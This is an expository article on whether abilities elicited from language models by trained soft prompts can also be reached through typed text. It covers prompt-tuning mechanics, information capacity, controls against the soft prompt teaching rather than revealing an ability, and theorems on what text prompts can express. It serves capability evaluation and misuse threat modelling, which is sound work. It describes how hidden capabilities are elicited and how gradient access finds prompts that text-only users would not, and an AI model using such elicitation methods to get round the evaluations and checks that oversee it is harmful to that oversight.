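# Whether abilities elicited only by soft prompts can be reached by users who send text

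## Soft prompts, text prompts and what "reachable" means

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors, trained by gradient descent and fed to a language model where words would normally go. Researchers developed the technique in 2021 as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. Evaluators, who test what models can do, have since found that a soft prompt sometimes brings out an ability that none of the written prompts they tried did. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) recommends using soft prompts this way because failing to bring out an ability with handwritten prompts doesn't show that the model lacks it.

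But most people who use a language model can send it only text, not vectors. So a high score from a soft prompt doesn't show whether any of them could get the same behaviour, which depends on how text enters the model.

### From text to output

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model replaces with the matching row of the embedding matrix, a large table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of (say) 4,096 numbers. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) writes the lookup as a multiplication. Each token is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of its number, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix $E$ copies out the right row. A 20-token text therefore reaches the first layer as a table with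 20 rows and 4,096 columns. From then on, the model uses only these vectors and not the token numbers.

Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. Attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. The developer's prompt, the user's input and the reply so far all sit in one sequence, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, so there is no special channel for instructions.

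### Where a soft prompt enters

A soft prompt skips the tokenizer and the embedding lookup. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), the embedding matrix turns the user's input into a table $X$ as usual. The trainer then stacks a second table $P$, which has $L$ rows of $d$ numbers each, on top of $X$. The joined table $[P; X]$ passes through the layers as if all of it had come from text.

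To choose the numbers in $P$, the trainer collects $N$ examples of the task, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and looks for the $P$ that minimises the average loss:

$$\ell(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid [P; X_i]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay frozen throughout. The loss on an example is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 only 0.11. At each step the trainer runs the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is the list of how much the loss would change if each number in $P$ moved a little. Then every number moves a small distance $\eta$ in the helpful direction:

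$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_P\,\ell(P)$$

Lester and colleagues repeated this 30,000 times per prompt. The backward pass runs through the whole network, so the trainer needs white-box access (the weights and the internal values) even though training doesn't change the weights. The method has no direct counterpart for text because there is nothing between one token and the next, so nobody can move a small distance from token 512 towards token 513.

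A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model it is used on. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, a five-vector prompt has 20,480 numbers, while the model has 11 billion weights. A few vectors can still change a model's behavior a lot. In one test, Nordby tried to make small open models repeat a single token indefinitely. On this task, a model with 410 million weights had a loss of 19.8 with no prompt, 0.16 with one trained vector and 0.0003 with four.

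Several groups arrived at the idea within months of each other. In *Prefix-Tuning* (January 2021), Li and Liang trained vectors that stand in for a prompt at every layer of the model. *GPT Understands, Too* (March 2021) used vectors only at the input, where they could go anywhere in the sequence. In April, Lester and colleagues simplified the scheme by putting the vectors only in front of the input. They found that with their largest model it matched fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a model by training its weights further.

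The difference between these methods matters to an evaluator because prefix-tuning sets internal values directly, while an input can influence them only indirectly. When Li and Liang had GPT-2 turn tables of restaurant data into sentences, full prefix-tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references, while the best input-only version scored 62.2. An evaluator who gets a surprising result from prefix-tuning should rerun the experiment with input vectors alone before asking whether text could produce the same result.

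### Text prompts inside the space of soft prompts

Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, because using its token embeddings as the rows of $P$ gives identical output. Not every soft prompt is a text prompt, since, as Petrov and colleagues note, a row of $P$ corresponds to a token only if it equals a row of $E$. Lester and colleagues sometimes started training from the embeddings of common words. Such a prompt corresponds to text before training, but almost certainly no longer does after the first gradient step.

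There are far more possible soft prompts than text prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible 20-token prompts. A soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 numbers that can vary continuously, and $10^{94}$ isolated points take up no volume in that space. Computers store numbers to limited precision, but even at 16 bits per number there are still around $10^{394{,}000}$ possible soft prompts. People who can only type have slightly fewer than $10^{94}$ options, because a tokenizer splits any given string in one standard way and so never produces certain token sequences.

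One useful fact follows from the inclusion alone. Write $T_L$ for the set of text prompts of length $L$, seen as tables of embeddings. Then

$$\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times d}} \ell(P) \;\le\; \min_{P \in T_L} \ell(P)$$

since the best of a larger set can't be worse than the best of a smaller set inside it. Li and Liang use this reasoning to treat their input-only result as a ceiling on what a search over text prompts could achieve. It has two weak spots. Gradient descent may miss the best soft prompt, and the inequality holds only at equal length, while a person at a keyboard is free to answer twenty vectors with two thousand tokens.

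In at least one model, a soft prompt can in practice produce more outputs than a text prompt of the same length. Petrov and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs, and there were more they hadn't found.

### Existing, findable and found

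"A text prompt could do this too" can mean three things, and people often slide from one to another.

In its weakest sense, which is the one used here, "reachable by text" means that some text prompt within the model's length limit produces the behaviour at the required level. In the notation above, some $P$ in $T_L$, with $L$ inside the limit, has $\ell(P) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest loss the evaluator will accept. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines success in nearly this way and requires a single prompt to work for all the questions in a task. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition from control theory, in which a single output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt steers the model to it. Meeting that definition is not evidence of an ability, because the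 prompt may only force one particular answer to one particular question.

An equivalent text is *findable* if it exists and a given user could discover it with that user's access, time and money. So the claim is incomplete until it names a user. A laboratory with gradients and a computing cluster may find a string that a text-only user, who can send text and read replies and nothing more, would never hit on. (Once the laboratory publishes the string, of course, everybody has it.)

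Someone has *found* an equivalent text when they have the text and have measured its score. This proves that such a text exists and that whoever found it was able to find it. A failed search proves much less. When Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make the true next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's top choice, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. They treat figures like this as a lower bound on what is reachable, because their search may have missed prompts that work.

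A suitable text prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a task with a single question and answer. This means that a candidate prompt can be checked quickly, with one run over the examples, but no known method finds a suitable prompt quickly in every case. However, the theorem is about the worst case. Its proof constructs a model and a task that together encode a logic puzzle, and a useful prompt for an ordinary trained model may be much easier to find.

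Proving that a soft prompt has no text equivalent normally means trying every text prompt, which is feasible only with a tiny vocabulary and short prompts. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using small networks trained to predict coin flips. The vocabulary has two tokens, so they could test all 64 six-token prompts. None made the networks predict a coin of bias 0.2 as well as possible, but a soft prompt of six trained vectors did. This proves that no text equivalent exists for that model, task and prompt length. With a real vocabulary and twenty-token prompts, an exhaustive search would take $10^{94}$ trials.

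Nordby remarks in passing that a text prompt with an effect similar to a soft prompt's "often exists". Nordby offers this as an assumption. It may be true, but it doesn't imply that users can find such a prompt.

### The evaluator's problem

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can convert dates between two historical calendars. Given only the question, the model gets 20% right. The evaluator trains a 20-vector soft prompt on worked examples, and with it the model gets 80% right on new dates. The evaluator then tries two hundred written prompts, with instructions, hints and requests to work step by step, and the model gets 35% right with the best of them.

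A natural way to report the gap is the recovered share, the text prompt's gain over the baseline divided by the soft prompt's gain over the same baseline:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{soft}} - s_{\text{base}}} = \frac{35 - 20}{80 - 20} = 25\%$$

The baseline score has to be subtracted from both the text prompt's score and the soft prompt's score before dividing. Dividing 35 by 80 gives 44%, which counts successes that the model managed unaided. The share also depends on the choice of baseline (an empty prompt, a generic one, or the best prompt written by hand), and it becomes unstable when the soft prompt's gain is small. It reflects the best text found so far, so a better search can only raise it.

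Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) observed this pattern in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. They trained 20-vector soft prompts for several hundred ordinary language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer. The tasks' own written descriptions scored about 0.24 in a check on the training tasks. Text that a second model had translated from the vectors scored 0.22 on held-out tasks, which they report as 32% of the soft prompt's performance. That percentage is the ratio of the two scores, without first subtracting what a generic prompt would score. If a generic prompt had scored 0.1, subtracting it from both would reduce the recovered share to 20%.

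It seems odd that a correct description of the task does so badly. This may be partly because the vectors encode details from their 450 training examples per task that the description leaves out, such as the exact answer format that the scoring rewards. If so, some of the gap has little to do with ability.

The calendar result has the same ambiguity, and more besides. The soft prompt may have taught the model the conversion rule. Or the model had the rule all along and no text can call it up, or some text can but no ordinary user would find it, or the two hundred prompts simply weren't very good. (Two hundred out of $10^{94}$ sounds hopeless, but people don't write prompts at random, so their failure is worth more than the fraction suggests.) These possibilities have different consequences, and it saves effort to take them in order:

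1. Check whether the soft prompt revealed the ability or taught it. If it taught the ability, there was nothing hidden in the model for a text to unlock.
2. Ask whether theory guarantees an equivalent text, and at what length.
3. Try to produce one. Replacing each vector with its nearest token is the cheapest attempt, though a misleading one, since vectors that solve one task can lie closest to words that describe another. Searching over tokens directly costs more. After that come attempts to put the vectors into plain words, or into longer text with examples.
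4. Set the outcome against a threat model, a statement of who might misuse the model, with what access and what resources. Text-only users and people who hold the weights need separate answers.
5. Decide whether the soft-prompt score can serve as a cautious upper bound on what those users could get out of the model.

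## Checking whether the soft prompt revealed the ability or taught it

This check comes first because gradient descent can write information from the training answers into the vectors, and that information may be why the model does well. In the calendar example, the 20 vectors might hold the conversion rule itself, in which case the model would have no hidden ability for a text to bring out.

### How much a soft prompt can hold

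A text prompt can hold little new information. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so 20 tokens hold about 312 bits. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits, holds $20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 1{,}310{,}720$ bits, or about 4,200 times as much.

A model can use only part of this theoretical capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They put a single trainable vector in front of a text, froze the model, and trained the vector until the model could predict each token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it. They repeated this with longer texts until accuracy fell below 99%. The longest book passage that met this threshold was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 80 for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

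The model would have guessed some of those tokens anyway, because English is predictable. To allow for this, Kuratov and colleagues counted how many bits it takes to encode the text using the model's predictions, first without the vector and then with it. The difference is the information the vector supplied. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 4,866 bits on books, about 7% of the 65,536 bits that one vector could in theory hold. It was nearly as high (4,541 bits) on strings of random words, where knowing English hardly helps.

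Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a prompt can store can't grow faster than linearly. If the growth were exactly proportional, 20 vectors would give Llama-3.1-8B about 97,000 bits, still some 300 times what 20 tokens hold. An arbitrary date in a 400-year span takes about 17 bits, so the vectors would have room for the answers to more than 5,000 calendar questions, or for the conversion rule, which would need far less.

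Storing a text is easier than storing a skill, though. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter test, in which the model had to write out the whole text from its own output without error. One vector still held 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. But the vectors made the model perform worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41% when a vector storing the passage was placed before the passage's plain text. The researchers also found that equally good vectors for the same text can lie far apart and point in nearly unrelated directions. This makes it hard to tell what a vector holds by inspecting it, so an evaluator has to use controls.

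### The same training on random weights

For this control, the evaluator resets all the model's weights to random numbers and trains a soft prompt on the same examples in the same way. A random network contains no information about calendars, so any accuracy above chance must come from the training examples.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran this control on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Researchers had been estimating how many facts BERT knew by giving it handwritten sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". On a benchmark of about 34,000 facts, handwritten prompts got 31.1% right and trained vectors got 48.6%. The training and test facts didn't overlap, and learning Dante's birthplace shouldn't help anyone guess John Donne's. So the extra 17.5 points looked like knowledge that the handwritten prompts had failed to elicit.

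But when Zhong and colleagues trained vectors on a BERT with random weights, it still got 19.9% right, against 50.8% for the real BERT on the same slightly smaller test set. Most of its correct answers came from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. For example, Antarctica was the correct answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on. The data also contained subtler patterns, such as that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

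They then sorted the test facts by whether simple predictors, fitted only to the training data, could get them right. On the facts the predictors got right, the trained vectors beat the handwritten prompts by 34 points. On the rest, they scored 9 points higher, 33.0% to 24.3%. The 9 points are the better estimate of what the vectors revealed, though even those may include some learning, since a better predictor might have found more patterns in the training data. Evaluators can use the same method on any task by scoring only the items that such a predictor gets wrong.

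A year later, the control seemed to give a much clearer result. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used prefix-tuning to test whether GPT-2 had learned grammar. With a trained prefix, the real GPT-2 labelled parts of speech with 94.3% accuracy. A GPT-2 with random weights reached 13.1%, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common label. On labelling names of people, places and organisations, the real model reached 93.8% and the random one 15.9%, the same as always choosing the most common label. The researchers concluded that the prefix had learned little by itself and that the grammar was in GPT-2.

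A high score on random weights counts strongly against the evaluator's result, but a low score supports it only weakly, because a random network may be hard to train through. Gradient descent may then fail to teach it things that it could easily teach a trained model. Zhong and colleagues saw signs of this with AutoPrompt, a method that searches for text prompts. AutoPrompt got nothing right on the random BERT, yet on the real one it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six kinds of fact. The difficulty isn't universal, since Genewein and colleagues got soft prompts to work even on an untrained transformer.

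### Shuffled answers

Another control uses the real model with scrambled answers. Li and colleagues gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech label, so that "table" might always count as an adverb. GPT-2 can't have known these labels, but with the prefix it still scored 74.5% on the test set, while the copy with random weights scored only 7.7%. So the prefix had taught the real model a long, arbitrary word list, and the control with random weights hadn't shown that it could.

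This shows that a high score alone can't prove that the ability was already there. It doesn't show that GPT-2 lacked grammar, since the real labels still scored 20 points higher. Li and colleagues also used a large prefix, with 200 positions and trained values at every layer, and trained it on about 116,000 examples. An evaluator who trains 20 input vectors on a few hundred examples runs less risk of teaching the ability, but should still run the control.

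If the evaluator trains a soft prompt on examples whose answers have been shuffled at random, accuracy on those examples shows how much the soft prompt can memorise. Accuracy on new examples shows how much of the gain is unrelated to the ability, because the shuffled data contain no rule to learn. For example, if the shuffled calendar prompt raises the score on new dates from 20% to 30% because the model now writes dates in the form that the scoring program expects, then about 10 of the original 60 points of gain probably came from formatting. A low score on new examples is harder to interpret, since shuffled training also pushes the model towards wrong answers, which may hide an improvement in format. The evaluator can avoid this problem by training a separate soft prompt only to copy dates in the right format.

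Short text prompts seem much less able to memorise, since five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold only 78 bits. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) searched automatically for five-token text prompts to classify images as a growing share of the labels was randomly changed. Accuracy on the training images fell together with accuracy on the test images, so the prompts weren't storing the wrong labels.

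### New items and unfamiliar items

Testing on new dates can show that a soft prompt does more than store the answers to its training questions. But the soft prompt could still have learned a rule during training, because a rule would also work on new dates.

A better test uses items that the rule in the training data doesn't cover. Suppose the two calendars are the Julian and the Gregorian. The gap between them was 11 days for most of the eighteenth century, 12 for most of the nineteenth and 13 in the twentieth. An evaluator could train the soft prompt only on eighteenth-century dates. Those dates can teach the model to add 11 days, but they contain nothing about the later gaps. If the model then adds 12 days to a date in 1850, that knowledge almost certainly came from its weights.

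If it adds 11 days, the evaluator has learned much less, because the model may know the right gap and the soft prompt may be overriding it. Soft prompts often transfer badly. When *Concentrate Attention* (2024) tested ordinary soft prompts on datasets from domains they weren't trained on, they scored 62–67% on judging whether film reviews were positive and 48–50%, about chance, on judging whether a sentence answers a question.

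### Prompt length and conditional distance

The remaining control is to train soft prompts of several lengths and compare their scores. If the model already has the ability, the prompt only has to trigger it, so a few vectors should be enough and more should add little. If the score keeps rising as the prompt gets longer, the vectors are more likely to be supplying information the model lacks. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found no significant correlation between prompt length and final accuracy on three tasks, as one would expect if the model could already do them.

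Nordby turned prompt length into a measure called conditional distance. Let $L(M, D, n)$ be the loss that model $M$ reaches on task data $D$ with a trained soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and let $T$ be the highest acceptable loss. The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that gets the loss down to $T$:

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}$$

Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For those, Nordby looks for the length at which another vector stops helping, called conditional saturation. With $\varepsilon$ as the smallest improvement worth counting, this is

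$$S(M,D) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) - L(M,D,n+1) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Nordby considers a behaviour natural to the model if one vector is enough to produce it, and distant if it takes many. If no number of vectors is enough, there may be no input that can produce the behaviour.

Nordby tried this on three small open Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The losses below are for the 410-million model, except for chess, where the largest model tested had 160 million.

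| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the next token | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path through a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
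| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The repetition result is the clearest case of a revealed ability. Language models commonly learn to continue repeating patterns, so the vector mainly has to specify which token to repeat. With one vector, the loss was lower in larger models, at 1.81 in the smallest and 0.158 in the largest.

The nine-token string needed 64 vectors to get close to zero. This is odd because Kuratov and colleagues got the same 410-million-parameter model to reproduce 72 tokens of random words from a single vector, so nine tokens should easily fit. But Nordby's model had to start repeating the string in the middle of unrelated text and keep going, which is a different task, and Nordby reports that training was unstable. Conditional distance therefore partly measures how well the training went.

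No soft prompt lowered the loss on ordinary next-token prediction for the Pile, the text the models were trained on. This makes sense, because the original training had already optimised the models for that task. The result is also useful because it shows that adding trained vectors doesn't automatically lower the loss. The small rise from 2.64 to 2.66 probably comes from incomplete training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) starts every vector as the embedding of a single space, which is one way to avoid such a rise at the start, because training then begins close to the model's normal behaviour.

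A large drop in loss can be misleading. When the task was to predict the token eight places ahead, one vector reduced the loss from 12.3 to 7.48, but Nordby found no obvious pattern in the model's outputs and suspected that the vector just made common tokens more likely.

For pathfinding, the model saw an 8×8 grid with obstacles and had to write the moves from one point to another, or say that there was no route. Here and in chess, a small trained network produced the soft prompt's vectors from settings such as the number of wasted moves or the players' ratings. Nordby argues that success implies the model can keep track of the board. But there are only six possible output symbols, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. Learning which symbols to use could therefore explain 1.9 points of the 3.1-point drop in loss. The rest may come from an ability the model already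 had, or from something the soft prompt learned from 43 million tokens of training data. Training the same prompts on a model with random weights would help to separate the two.

The chess result looks more like teaching. The loss was still falling at 64 vectors and reached 0.91 at 1,024, where the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concluded that the models probably had no significant hidden chess ability, only some components that a long prompt could use for things like formatting moves. The experiments ran on one graphics card, and most of the prompts hadn't finished training, so the saturation points are rough.

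### How much information the training supplied

Counting vectors is a crude way to measure information when a single vector can hold thousands of bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it from the training run instead. They designed the measure for fine-tuning, but it works for any trainable numbers, including those in a soft prompt $P$. Before each training step, record the loss on the next example, which the model hasn't yet seen. Add these losses up over the $n$ examples, then subtract what the finished prompt $P^*$ would lose on $n$ new ones:

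$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(P_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(P^*)$$

Suppose there are 100 examples and the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 0.5. If the loss reaches 0.5 within the first ten examples and stays there, the excess is about 12 bits. If it takes all 100, the excess is about 125 bits. With random labels, the expected excess is zero because nothing learned from them helps on new examples.

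A revealed ability should usually score low on this measure. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to settle which kind of answer is wanted. Fine-tuning experiments fit this. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the gap in performance.

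A low figure doesn't prove that the soft prompt revealed the ability, because teaching a simple rule such as "add 11 days" can also produce a low figure. The figure also depends on the training method, and a soft prompt that learns slowly will get a higher figure than it should. Format can distort the figure too, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

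The argument that training revealed an ability, rather than taught it, is strongest when the trained part is too small to contain the ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed a model with 8 billion weights by training 13 numbers, and it then solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits, less than a 20-token text prompt. That is too little to hold a method for solving maths problems, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. The small change worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Training on worked answers took changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

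Soft prompts are rarely that small, but they may still work mainly by changing how a model uses what it knows. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a 256-vector soft prompt that closed most of the gap between a 20-billion-weight model and a version with extra reinforcement learning in maths. On 100 held-out questions, the soft prompt did this mainly by making the model check its intermediate results.

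### What a pass and a fail allow the evaluator to say

Suppose the calendar prompt passes. It still scores about 80% on dates from other centuries, a few vectors do nearly as well as 20, and the prompts trained on random weights or shuffled answers fail. The evaluator can then say that the model already had most of what it needs to convert dates, and that input vectors can elicit this ability. The 80% is a minimum for what input vectors can elicit, because better training might raise it. It is still unknown whether any text could do the same.

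The result could fail this check because the copy with random weights does nearly as well, or because the soft prompt has only learned to add 11 days. The evaluator then can't offer the 80% as evidence of a hidden ability, but can't say that the model lacks the ability either, because the best handwritten prompt got 35% right, against 20% with no prompt. A text-only user who already knows the conversion rule could type it in, but that user would be supplying the knowledge rather than getting it from the model.

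Many results will fall in between, and then the control's score should be used as the baseline. If a prompt that teaches only the date format scores 30%, the share of the soft prompt's gain that the best handwritten prompt recovers drops from 25% to $(35-30)/(80-30) = 10\%$.

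## Whether an equivalent text must exist

Even if the calendar soft prompt passes these controls, no theorem establishes whether some text can also bring out the ability in an ordinary trained model. Researchers have instead proved results about arbitrary answers, prompts and answers that grow without limit, specially built models, and ideal predictors. These results still help an evaluator judge which kinds of ability a short text can't bring out, and when a longer text might.

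### Counting prompts and answers

If a model always picks its most probable token, ten-token prompts cannot produce every twenty-token answer to a given question, because each prompt leads to only one answer and there are far fewer prompts than answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$ ten-token prompts and $50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ twenty-token answers, so the prompts can produce at most about one in every $10^{47}$ answers.

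Sampling answers at random hardly changes this. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so at most 100 answers can have a probability of 1% or more. Ten-token prompts could therefore produce at most $10^{49}$ answers with that probability, a tiny fraction of the $10^{94}$ answers. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model and any question, once answers are long enough compared with the prompt, there is some answer that no prompt of that length can produce at the required loss.

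But nearly all of those $10^{94}$ answers are gibberish. The answers that matter for an ability follow from the questions by a rule, which the model may already have. A 20-token prompt holds about 312 bits and an arbitrary date takes about 17, so 20-token prompts can't produce every possible set of made-up answers to 19 calendar questions. But if the model already has the real conversion rule, a few words naming the two calendars might be enough for any number of questions. The counting argument therefore mainly affects soft prompts that supply information the model lacks. Those that memorised their training answers probably have no short text equivalent, but a short text may well replace a soft prompt that only triggers an existing rule.

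Petrov and colleagues use similar counting to compare tokens with vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most 50,000 of the $50{,}000^{50{,}000}$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. They built a transformer in which a single input vector can select any of these assignments. Each number in the vector stores the answer to one question, and the network looks it up. So a soft prompt can in principle do something that no text of the same length can, at least in a network built for it.

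### Short prompts, long prompts and logic puzzles

Yu and colleagues have the most direct results on text prompts. They consider a transformer with fixed weights and a single prompt that must work for every question in a finite list. The prompt must have polynomial length, which they define as at most $c \cdot \ell^{\,d}$ tokens, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants.

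They prove that such prompts are incomplete. For some lists of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers at the required loss by changing the prompt alone. They construct two questions for which the model's outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer. By the counting argument, a short prompt can't specify two long arbitrary answers, but a prompt long enough to specify them makes the outputs too similar to give both answers at the required loss.

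This result depends on answers having no maximum length. For answers with a maximum length, Yu and colleagues prove nearly the opposite. For any list of questions in which none is the beginning of another, some transformer can produce any desired answers if it gets the right prompt. Dates are short, so incompleteness is no reason to think that the calendar ability lacks a text equivalent.

Another theorem covers prompts that grow more slowly than the answers, such as a 100-token prompt for a 10,000-token answer. Once the answers are long enough, the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it, because the prompt shares the model's attention with the growing answer. With fixed weights, attention scores can't exceed some maximum, so a short prompt's share eventually shrinks towards zero.

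However, "long enough" may be very long. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a token that scores 10 points above the others gets as much weight as $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ of them. One such token in the prompt could receive at least half of an attention head's attention until the answer reached about 22,000 tokens.

It also matters that the loss is measured on each token given the correct answer up to that point. Suppose a short prompt only makes the model start with the right method, and the model can continue from there without help. Most tokens come after the start, so the average loss is already low without the prompt, and the theorem is of little use here. Yet a user who left the prompt out would get a wrong answer.

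Very long prompts have the reverse problem, which Yu and colleagues call the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". When two questions have the same length and end in the same token, a model with a long enough prompt gives any answer longer than the questions almost the same probability for both, because the question gets only a tiny share of the attention. With $N$ such questions, each with a different answer, the model has to spread its probability over all $N$ answers, so the average loss can't fall much below $\ln N$. For 100 questions that is 4.6, the same loss as guessing among the 100 answers at random.

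Here too the theorem doesn't give a practical length. People already ask questions at the end of book-length prompts and get answers that depend on the question, so current models can handle fairly long prompts before their answers stop depending on it. Calendar questions also fall outside the theorem, since their answers aren't longer than the questions.

Prompts can avoid both problems if their length is proportional to the answer's. Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers, and it can't be true of all transformers, because some produce the same output whatever the prompt.

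The NP-completeness result makes it very unlikely that any quick test can determine, for every model and task, whether a suitable prompt exists. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For every such puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In effect, the prompt serves as a proposed solution and the transformer checks it. Determining whether a suitable prompt exists is just as hard when the model always picks its most probable token.

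A prompt that works on a finite list of questions may not work on others. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to guarantee similar accuracy on new questions grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Their formula is conservative because it covers every possible prompt at once. For 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires about 183,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that accuracy on new questions is within 10 percentage points of accuracy on the examples. An evaluator who already has a particular text can instead test it on a few hundred new dates.

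### Limits that soft prompts share with text

Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, so text can't do anything that no soft prompt can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves results about both what soft prompts can do and what they can't. First, it constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right soft prompt, provided the function's output doesn't change too fast as its input changes. The construction divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function its own prompt. The transformer's weights contain all of these functions, and the prompt selects one.

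For a single-layer transformer with fixed weights, Wang and colleagues construct, under mild conditions, two examples that no soft prompt can fit both at once, however many vectors it has. Both inputs end in the same token, and the direction of the prompt's contribution at that position depends only on the prompt and that token. The contribution therefore points in the same direction for both examples, but the two correct outputs need contributions in incompatible directions.

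They tested this on three such pairs of examples. Beyond a certain length, adding more vectors stopped reducing the error, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, brought it below $10^{-10}$. They didn't extend this construction to models with many layers.

Petrov and colleagues explain the restriction in terms of attention. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share it gives to a prefix of one vector $s$. Adding the prefix changes the attention to the rest of the input, and the output $t_i$ of the attention head, as follows:

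$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a_i\,W_V s + (1-a_i)\,t_i$$

where $W_V$ is one of the head's fixed weight matrices. Suppose a position gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three words. If the prefix takes half of the total, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix can mix a fixed vector into the output, but it can't make this head look at the words in a different order of importance.

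Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning had 0% accuracy. When they trained a model on four tasks without indicating which one to do, a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

Prefixes could also combine skills. A 40-layer model had learned to sort and to add one, but had never seen the two tasks combined. With a prefix, it reached 93% on the combination. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred, even though two layers are enough for that task. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can elicit and combine skills but can't teach entirely new ones.

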